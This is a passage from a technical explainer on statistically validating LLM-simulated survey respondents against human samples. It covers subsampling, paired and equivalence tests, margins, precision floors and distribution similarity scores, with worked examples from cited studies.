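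The quantity was the difference between two human samples' ratings of how far the physician had acted from duty. The second sample, which had heard about the events some time later, rated this motive 0.34 points lower. When given the wording and mix of ages that matched each sample, the five models produced differences between −0.06 and +0.07. The prediction interval, −0.08 to +0.07, was far from the human difference. It is based on five older models that Wu and Dreher selected, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Wu and Dreher also warn that the two human samples differed in recruitment and age, so the 0.34 may not be an effect of the wording.

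### Drawing simulated samples as small as the human one

Another check removes the advantage of a large simulated group. Wu and Dreher had 200 simulated people in each condition, against about 30 humans in the smaller of their two samples. They drew 300 random subsamples from each model's answers, each matching the human group's size in every condition, and repeated their tests on all of them.

One of these tests compared how strongly perceived hostile motives were linked to judgements of character in humans and in models. Humans who thought that the physician wanted to harm a colleague judged the physician's character less favourably, and this link was weaker in most models. The difference between humans and the model was significant in more than 99 percent of subsamples for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, in 75 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and in 59 percent for GPT-4o. The finding for GPT-4o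 therefore depends partly on having more simulated people than real ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was significant in every subsample but fell just short of significance in the full data (p = 0.051). The estimates for this model are unreliable because all its ratings of duty were identical in two conditions.

For example, if 2,000 simulated people answer in sample B's proportions, the t-test against the 200 humans gives p = 0.003. If the researcher instead repeatedly draws 200 of the 2,000 at random and tests each draw against the humans, about 65 percent of the draws give p < 0.05. The underlying difference between the means is the same, but a study with 200 people in each group would fail to detect it about 35 percent of the time.

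Subsampling corrects for the size of the simulated group but does not solve the problem of independence, because a subsample of 30 answers still comes from one model. It also discards data. If the claim concerns only this model and this prompt, it is better to use all the answers and report the size of the difference with a confidence interval.

### Simulated people matched to particular respondents

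Some simulations give every real respondent a simulated counterpart, with the same age, education and earlier answers. The two groups are then not independent of each other, since a respondent who strongly disagrees will tend to have a counterpart who disagrees too. A paired test works with the difference within each pair. With n pairs, and a correlation r between the scores of the two members, the variance of the average difference is

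(s_h² + s_s² − 2r × s_h × s_s) / n

An ordinary two-group test leaves out the term with r, so when r is positive it overestimates the uncertainty and can miss a real difference. If sample B's 200 simulated people were counterparts of the 200 humans and r were 0.5, the standard error of the difference in means would fall from 0.108 to 0.077, and the p-value from 0.03 to 0.002.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK to give their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale. The participants then read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their views again. Six models predicted each person's second answer from the first answer, the same comments and a description of the person's background and personality. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5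 mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They tested for bias with a paired permutation test, which swaps human and simulated answers only within pairs. Each swap reverses the sign of that pair's difference. After correcting for testing six models, they found a significant bias only in Llama 3.3 70B, with an average difference of 0.12 points. Each person contributed three pairs, one per topic, so a stricter test would reverse the signs of all three together.

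All six models' distributions differed from the human one on a chi-squared test, which compares how many people gave each answer (p < 0.0001). Five of the six models gave too few extreme answers at one or both ends of the scale, and most gave too many neutral ones. The test ignores the pairing, but when pairs are positively correlated, that usually makes a test less likely to detect a difference, so the result is not in much doubt.

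The paired test could not detect this because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. GPT-5 mini had the smallest average difference, 0.01 points, but its typical prediction was 0.82 points away from the real person's answer, compared with 0.64 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A study that claims to simulate individuals should therefore report the average size of the errors as well as a paired test.

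Much of the agreement also came from the participants' own first answers. When the models had to generate those answers too, from only the personal descriptions, the paired test rejected all six (p < 0.0001).

### Choices that more answers cannot average out

Generating more answers reduces only the uncertainty from variation between runs of an identical prompt. Kutzner and colleagues note that a model's answers can also change when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, or when the model version or settings change. Running one prompt on one version many times gives no information about either kind of change.

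Cummins measured this variation across 252 ways of simulating the same 85 people. Among the humans, belief that people get what they deserve correlated at 0.26 with preference between two racial groups. The simulations' estimates of that correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 Turbo with a randomness setting of 1. Raising the setting to 1.5 gave −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00. Randomness between runs does not explain the spread, because the 31 configurations with randomness set to zero covered the same range.

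Some of the apparent error, though, comes from having only 85 people. When Cummins split them at random into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the simulations' error of 0.26. A small human sample limits how well anyone can tell a good configuration from one that matched by chance. In one trial, the configuration that best matched one half had an error of 0.003 on that half and 0.38 on the other.

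Cummins then applied 66 configurations to a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, using 500 respondents to a 2016 US election survey. The original study had tested whether GPT-3 could reproduce the associations among eleven survey answers, such as party, church attendance and interest in politics. Agreement between the simulated and human associations had been 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Cummins used GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.3, and got values from 0.23 to 0.84. Thirteen configurations produced nothing usable, partly because models refused to guess a person's age, sex or race.

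Here, a configuration chosen on half of the respondents still worked on the other half, with agreement of 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. Cummins recommends making this split standard practice, along with fixing a criterion for success beforehand and reporting how the results vary across plausible configurations.

A simulation that gives stable results may still be wrong. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research centre's blog post from November, describes a survey about plant-based meat alternatives that Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran in three weekly waves. They collected three human samples and generated 21 synthetic data sets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The post does not give the model versions. The study covers 123 survey variables and 11,648 observations.

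Jahn and colleagues scored how consistently each method reproduced its own results from one wave to the next:

| Source of the answers | Average consistency across waves |
|---|---|
| Simple batches from a single prompt | 0.59 |
| Respondents generated one after another | 0.75 |
| Varied personas first, then a larger sample built from them | 0.86 |
| Human samples | 0.87 |

The most elaborate method was almost as consistent as people, but average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions. The better methods improved agreement much less than they improved consistency. A company that checked its simulated panel only by running it again would have found it about as reliable as a human one.

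### How many people an unlimited sample is worth

If the average answer in the population is 3.00 and a model's average for the prompt is 3.24, the typical error of a simulated mean based on m answers is

√(0.24² + s_s²/m)

With 200 simulated people like sample B's, this is 0.25, and with 20,000 it is 0.24. As the sample grows, the 95 percent confidence interval around the simulated mean narrows from ±0.15 to ±0.015, so the population's true average falls further outside it.

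A random sample of 21 people would also have a typical error of 0.24. An unlimited number of answers from this model is therefore as informative about the population's average as answers from 21 people. This is within the range of 6 to 23 people that Bang and colleagues found for sixteen models on older survey questions.

Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, derives a similar limit for training. Under the paper's assumptions, training the same type of model on more data lowers its prediction error no further than the variance of human answers plus the square of the remaining gap between the model's average and the human average. Generating more answers estimates the model's average of 3.24 more precisely but does not reduce that gap, and only human data can show that the figure should have been 3.00.

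## Can any of these measures show that simulated and human scores match?

A non-significant Kolmogorov–Smirnov or Mann–Whitney test does not show that simulated and human scores match. An *equivalence test* can support the narrower claim that one chosen feature of the two groups differs by less than a margin fixed in advance. Similarity scores such as 1 − D describe how close two distributions are, but they mean little without knowing what two human samples would score against each other.

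### What a non-significant result leaves open

Suppose a researcher surveys ten people and simulates ten more. The human answers have the same proportions as the reference human sample: one 1, two 2s, four 3s, two 4s and one 5. The simulated answers follow sample C, with five 3s and five 4s. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives p ≈ 0.33 by permutation, the Mann–Whitney test gives 0.22 and Welch's t-test gives 0.24. The researcher could truthfully report no significant difference on any of the three tests.

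Yet sample C is the worst of the three simulated samples. With 200 people in each group and the same proportions, all three p-values are below 0.0001. D is 0.30 and the probability of superiority is 0.65 at both sample sizes, so only the amount of evidence has changed. In a more extreme example from Stata's manual, which compares three observations with four, D is 0.5, half its maximum, but the exact p-value is 0.66.

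A researcher who treats a non-significant result as a match has a reason to collect little data, because small samples make differences harder to detect. This mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result. With enough data, however, a standard test will reject even a simulation that is good enough for its purpose.

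### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses. Its null hypothesis is that the groups differ by at least a margin δ, so a significant result is evidence that they differ by less. The usual procedure is *two one-sided tests*, often shortened to TOST. For a difference in means with standard error SE, the researcher computes

t₁ = (difference + δ) / SE and t₂ = (difference − δ) / SE

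The groups count as equivalent if t₁ is above about 1.65 and t₂ is below about −1.65. The first result rules out a simulated mean that is too low by δ or more, and the second rules out one that is too high by δ or more. Each test runs at the 5 percent level. Because both must succeed, the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5 percent, with no correction needed for running two tests. The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

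Sample A, the narrow one, passes the equivalence test with a margin of 0.20 human standard deviations, which is 0.22 points on the rating scale. It passes even though its spread is less than half the human spread and it contains no scores of 1 or 5. The two means are equal and the standard error is 0.084 points, so t₁ is 2.62, t₂ is −2.62 and p is about 0.005. The 90 percent interval for the difference in means runs from −0.13 to 0.13 human standard deviations, which is within the margin.

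The result is correct for means, but a claim about spread needs its own test with its own margin. The table adds a test of the SD ratio, with an illustrative margin of 0.80 to 1.25, and includes the two-humped sample and the sample with no extreme answers. Each group has 200 people, and the intervals for the SD ratio use a large-sample approximation.

| Sample | Difference in means, in human SDs (90% interval) | Within ±0.20? | SD ratio (90% interval) | Within 0.80 to 1.25? |
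|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (narrower) | −0.13 to 0.13 | Yes | 0.36 to 0.47 | No |
| B (slightly higher) | 0.06 to 0.38 | No | 0.88 to 1.08 | Yes |
| C (narrower and higher) | 0.33 to 0.58 | No | 0.43 to 0.49 | No |
| Two-humped | −0.16 to 0.16 | Yes | 0.92 to 1.09 | Yes |
| No extremes | −0.14 to 0.14 | Yes | 0.65 to 0.77 | No |

The two-humped sample passes both tests, although most of its members chose 2 or 4 and most humans did not. An equivalence claim therefore has to specify which feature it covers. In a theoretical paper, for example, Yang uses "equivalence" for a model's predictions of average answers and states that the results are "not about equality of response distributions".

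Too little spread even makes the equivalence test on means easier to pass, because it shrinks the standard error. With 200 people in each group, a simulation that reproduced the human population perfectly would pass at a margin of ±0.20 only a little more than a quarter of the time, while one with sample A's proportions would pass about two-thirds of the time. By Lakens's calculation, a perfect match needs 429 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of passing at ±0.20, and 1,713 at ±0.10.

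### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the smallest error that would matter for the intended use. In medicine, patients' reports can sometimes set it. For example, *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a 100-millimetre pain scale on which people with lower back pain begin to report feeling "slightly better" after a change of 9 millimetres.

A researcher can judge whether a margin is narrow enough by considering the decision that the simulated scores will inform. Maier and colleagues analysed purchase ratings of 57 personal care products, whose average ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Sample A's margin of 0.22 points would be too wide for choosing between such products, because an error within the margin could reverse their order. The same margin might be adequate for finding out whether a town broadly supports a new park.

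Lakens suggests that psychologists with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample is large enough to detect. With 100 people in each group, that gives ±0.41 standard deviations. The rule keeps the test feasible, but it works poorly for validating simulations because a smaller human sample gives a wider margin.

However researchers justify the equivalence margin, they have to set it before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could always pass the test by choosing a wide enough margin.

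### Equivalence in rank and in the whole distribution

The Mann–Whitney test has equivalence versions. *Mann-Whitney test for equivalence of two continuous distributions of arbitrary shape* (Wellek and Ziegler) documents an R function that tests whether the probability of superiority lies within a chosen distance of one half. As its title suggests, it assumes continuous scores. For ratings, *A distribution-free two-sample equivalence test allowing for tied observations* (Wellek and Hampel, 1999) uses only pairs with different scores and tests whether one group has the higher score in close to half of them. When ties are common, this proportion is further from one half than the probability of superiority (0.58 instead of 0.56 for sample B), so a margin suited to one measure is wrong for the other. R Project's *wilcox TOST* documents a function that runs two one-sided Wilcoxon tests and can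 also report the probability of superiority.

Researchers can also check whether the 90 percent interval for the probability of superiority from the Brunner–Munzel test, which allows for unequal spreads, lies inside the margin. If scores are normal, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations corresponds to a probability of superiority of 0.556, so a comparable margin is 0.444 to 0.556. Sample A passes again, with an interval of 0.455 to 0.545, but Sample B fails because its interval, roughly 0.51 to 0.61, extends past the upper limit.

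For whole distributions, Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, build equivalence tests on the *maximum mean discrepancy*. This measure starts from a function k that scores how similar two answers are. It then compares the average similarity within each group with the average similarity between the groups:

MMD² = average k(human, human) + average k(simulated, simulated) − 2 × average k(human, simulated)

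If the kernel k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between the two groups' shares at each answer. Its value against the human sample is 0.08 for sample B, 0.42 for the two-humped sample and 0.45 for sample A. Unlike the tests on the mean, it detects the two humps.

Liu and Gandy turn the measure into a test in two ways, one using a normal approximation and the other using the bootstrap. The normal approximation gives more power, but it produces too many false findings of equivalence when the margin is small. The bootstrap controls that error better. Both versions require a margin in units that have no everyday meaning. Liu and Gandy propose using the smallest margin that gives the test a chosen power, which has the same drawback as Lakens's fallback.

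D is easier to interpret, and on a five-point scale a researcher can test it with ordinary methods because there are only four gaps between the cumulative distributions to check. If the 90 percent interval for each gap lies within ±δ, the data support the claim that D is below δ. For sample B, with 200 people in each group, the interval that extends furthest from zero is at a score of 3 and reaches 0.158. B therefore meets a margin of 0.16 but not one of 0.15.

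A small D does not rule out larger differences at individual answers. *Similarity of samples and trimming* (2012) notes that two distributions can have a small D but a large *total variation distance*, the share of people who would have to change their answers to make the distributions identical. For the sample with no extreme answers, D is 0.10 and the total variation distance is 0.20. For the two-humped sample, D is 0.15 and the total variation distance is 0.40.

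When the simulated sample is very large, the share of simulated answers at each score is known almost exactly, so a researcher can treat those shares as fixed and test whether the human shares are equivalent to them. The R package *EQUIVNONINF*, on CRAN, includes a test of this kind for answers in categories.

### The floor set by the human sample

An equivalence test can also fail because the human sample is too small, however good the simulation is. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) works this out for treatment effects, the differences that interventions make to people's average answers. Even with unlimited simulated data, the 90 percent interval for the difference between the simulated and human effects is ±1.645 × SE_H, where SE_H is the standard error of the human effect. A simulation that is independent of the human data cannot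 pass with a margin below this *precision floor*.

For an experiment with two equal groups, or arms, and effects in standard deviations, SE_H is about √(2/n), where n is the number of people per arm. Setting the floor below δ gives

n > 2 × (1.645/δ)²

which is about 136 people per arm for a margin of ±0.20 and about 540 for ±0.10. These are bare minimums. A human experiment of exactly that size would allow a pass only if the simulated and human effects were identical.

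Shao and colleagues then checked how much a pass proves. They compared each simulation with a *zero reference*, a prediction that the intervention does nothing. It passes whenever

|human effect| + 1.645 × SE_H < δ

so anyone can calculate its result before running a model. They applied the check to GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments, which another research team had published. GPT-4 is several generations old, but the check concerns the human experiments as much as the model.

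GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.81 with the observed effects across 156 comparisons. At a margin of ±0.20 standard deviations, 58 of its predictions passed the equivalence test. A reference that always predicts zero effect passed in 72 comparisons, including 42 of the 58 where GPT-4 passed. Many of the human effects were so small that predicting no effect was accurate enough to pass.

The better evidence for GPT-4 is in the other 16 passes, where the zero reference failed. Shao and colleagues calculated that a model with the same amount of noise but no real response to the interventions would produce 1.58 such cases on average, so GPT-4 did respond to the content of the experiments. The total of 58 passes could not show this, because such a model would be expected to pass 61.4 times.

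Fixing the margin in advance matters here too. When Shao and colleagues picked a different margin for each comparison after seeing the predictions, the expected number of cases in which a model with no response beat the zero reference rose from 1.58 to 48.9. GPT-4's figure rose to 63.

Their preregistered audit of Claude Sonnet 5.5 shows that a simulation can pass an equivalence test even when it responds weakly to a message. They reconstructed two experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change. The messages changed human participants' intentions to speak up by only 0.007 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.031 in the other. Sonnet passed three of four equivalence tests on intentions at ±0.10, and the zero reference passed all four. The message was meant to change people's beliefs about what others think, and on that measure the human average moved by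 0.351 standard deviations and Sonnet's by 0.065. Simulated people who had underestimated support the most did revise their beliefs the most, to nearly the same degree as real people.

An equivalence test can also show that a model fails to reproduce a difference found in human scores. Wu and Dreher found a 0.34-point difference between two human samples, but the two sets of ratings from each of the five models they tested were equivalent within a margin of 0.20 points.

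### What carries over to score distributions

The floor also applies to a comparison of average scores. The human standard error here is for one mean instead of a difference between two, so fewer people are needed. A margin of ±0.20 human standard deviations requires at least 68 people, and ±0.10 requires at least 271. With 200 humans, the floor is 0.12. A reasonable chance of success requires more people: 80 percent power at ±0.20 takes about 214 humans, even if the simulation is perfect and the simulated sample unlimited. Generating more simulated people, or subsampling them to match the human group, does not lower the floor.

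With 200 people who answer like the reference human sample, we also can't show that any simulation's cumulative shares at scores 2 and 3 differ from the human shares by less than about 0.05.

A score distribution has no effect that could be zero, so a score comparison needs a different reference from zero: a set of answers that uses no information about the question or the people. Suppose every simulated person chooses 3. The 90 percent interval for the difference in means from the reference human sample is ±0.12 human standard deviations, so this simulation passes the equivalence test at ±0.20. It would pass for any question whose human average is near the middle of the scale. A test on means therefore shows something about the model only if the human averages differ from a guess made without that information.

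For comparisons across many questions, a stronger baseline predicts the overall distribution of human answers for every question. A predictor like this beat every model in Moon and colleagues' noodle survey.

### From D to a similarity score

Many papers report a similarity score instead of a test. Maier and colleagues subtract the Kolmogorov–Smirnov D from 1, so that 1 means identical distributions, and average the result over 57 surveys. A large personal care company ran the surveys, which had 150 to 400 American participants each and 9,300 in total. Seven of the nine authors work for PyMC Labs, a consultancy that has published the study's method as software, and the other two work for Colgate-Palmolive.

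The method, *semantic similarity rating*, avoids asking the model for a number. It works in these steps:

1. GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash plays a shopper with a given age, income and so on, sees the product and replies in a sentence or two to the question of how likely it is to buy.
2. A second model converts the reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for five reference statements, which range from an unlikely purchase to a very likely one.
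3. The program measures how closely the reply's embedding points in the same direction as each reference statement's.
4. It subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and divides the results by their sum, which gives a probability for each rating from 1 to 5.

Suppose a reply has similarities of 0.60, 0.62, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.67 to the five statements. Subtracting the lowest similarity from each leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.07, which add up to 0.25. Dividing each by 0.25 gives the reply a probability of 0 percent for a score of 1, 8 percent for a 2, 24 percent for a 3, 40 percent for a 4 and 28 percent for a 5. Maier and colleagues repeat this with six sets of reference statements and average the probabilities.

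A single reply therefore already has a spread, with a standard deviation of 0.91 in this example. Even if all 200 simulated shoppers gave exactly the same reply, the panel would still seem to contain people who disagree, so a realistic spread from this method is weak evidence that the simulated people differ from one another. Maier and colleagues also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and they note that how well the statements work on other surveys is unknown.

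Besides comparing distributions, Maier and colleagues measured how well the simulation ranked the products by correlating the simulated and human average ratings across the 57 surveys. The products' averages were so close together that even a second human panel would rank them somewhat differently. To estimate how well two human panels would agree, they split each survey's participants into two random halves 2,000 times and correlated the halves' averages. They then divided the model's correlation by this test–retest correlation, which was roughly 0.8.

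| Method | Model and product information | Share of the human test–retest correlation | Average of 1 − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | GPT-4o, image | 79–82% | 0.26–0.29 |
| Direct rating | GPT-4o, text only | 89–90% | 0.36–0.37 |
| Written reply, same model assigns the rating | GPT-4o, image | 85% | 0.72 |
| Semantic similarity rating | GPT-4o, image | 90% | 0.88 |
| Semantic similarity rating | GPT-4o, text only | 83% | 0.84 |
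| Semantic similarity rating, no personal details | Gemini 2.0 Flash, image | 16% | 0.91 |

The direct ratings ranked products well, but they bunched around 3, so their distributions were badly wrong. The new method greatly improved the distributions. It improved GPT-4o's ranking when the model saw an image of the product, but with a text description the direct ratings ranked the products better. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it improved the ranking in both cases, from about 81 to 91 percent of the test–retest figure with an image and from about 68 to 73 percent with text.

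The simulation in the last row has the best similarity score but can barely tell products apart. Without personal details, Gemini gave nearly every product high ratings, as most real shoppers had, so the distributions matched. A simulation can therefore get a high similarity score just by repeating the usual human answers. The 16 percent is an average over the six sets of reference statements, and the best single set reached 50 percent.

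The test–retest figure is also lower than the true maximum, because both halves of a human survey contain sampling noise. If the halves correlate at 0.8, a simulation that reproduced every product's true average would correlate with one of them at √0.8, or 0.89, which is 112 percent of the test–retest figure. The method's 90 percent is therefore a good result, but it leaves more room for improvement than it seems to.

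*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) tested the same method on replies from other subjects. When a language model rated the replies, the ratings had a variance of 0.21 to 0.23, compared with 0.87 for semantic similarity rating. But on 69 test cases, semantic similarity rating assigned the intended rating 65 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for Claude and 83 percent for GPT-4o. Some of its extra variance therefore comes from rating errors rather than variety among the simulated people.

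Even a close match between distributions doesn't show why people answered as they did. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, used semantic similarity rating with Gemma 4 31B to simulate 94 Indian women who had judged three sunscreen concepts. The reasons language models gave often sounded plausible but repeated the product description instead of the real person's reasons for accepting or rejecting it. A company needs the real reasons to decide whether to lower the price or change the texture.

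### What would two human samples score?

Maier and colleagues give a human baseline for their correlations and none for 1 − D. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether 0.88 is nearly perfect or clearly deficient. If the scores are continuous, the average D between two samples from the same population is approximately

0.87 × √((n+m)/(nm))

Two random samples of 200 people from the same population have an average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of about 0.09, which gives a similarity (one minus the distance) of about 0.91. With 50 people in each sample, the average distance is about 0.17 and the similarity about 0.83. A similarity of 0.88 between simulated and human scores would therefore be slightly lower than expected between two human samples of 200, but higher than expected between two of 50.

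Ratings on a five-point scale give a stricter baseline, because D is the largest of only four gaps. For two groups of 200 who answer like the reference human sample, the average D is about 0.05 and the similarity about 0.95. The semantic similarity ratings have an average D of 0.12, so they are modestly further from the human answers than a second human sample would probably be, but far closer than GPT-4o's direct ratings, at 0.63 to 0.74. The 2,000 random splits that produced the test–retest figure could also have given an exact baseline for D with little extra computation.

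A similarity score also needs to be compared with the score random answers would get. If the simulated people answered at random, with 20 percent choosing each rating, D against the reference human sample would be 0.10 and the similarity 0.90, higher than sample A (0.80) or sample C (0.70). Random answers would score this well because the human distribution is centred and fairly broad. They would score much lower against shoppers who mostly choose 4 and 5.

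Other similarity scores have the same weakness. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared simulated and human answers to security surveys. The models looked close to the human experts on a score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. A score based on the chi-squared statistic, which heavily penalises errors in rarely chosen answers, showed large mismatches for most models. Sample A would get 0.83 on the Jensen–Shannon type of score despite having no extreme answers.

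How much two groups of people normally differ also depends on the statistic. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) calls this difference the "human floor" and measures it by comparing two separate groups of respondents, with the comparison group the same size as the simulated sample. Across its surveys, the spread of answers within each political party differed by at most 4 percent between the human groups, while the share of variation that party membership explained differed by as much as 20 percent. A simulation that is 15 percent off would be outside the human range on the first statistic and inside it on the second.

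*Plausible but Not Valid* scored 37 language models from August 2026 or earlier on how well they reproduced a Lithuanian workplace survey. The score combined six kinds of evidence, including distributions, correlations and reliability. The best model scored 0.81, while the real answers of the 100 people the models were imitating scored 0.89. A statistical model fitted to other employees' answers, with no language model in it, scored 0.82. Without these two comparisons, 0.81 might have looked like a success. The study also trained a simple classifier to tell simulated respondents from real ones. For the typical model, the classifier ranked a random simulated respondent as more likely to be simulated than a random real one 99 percent of the time.
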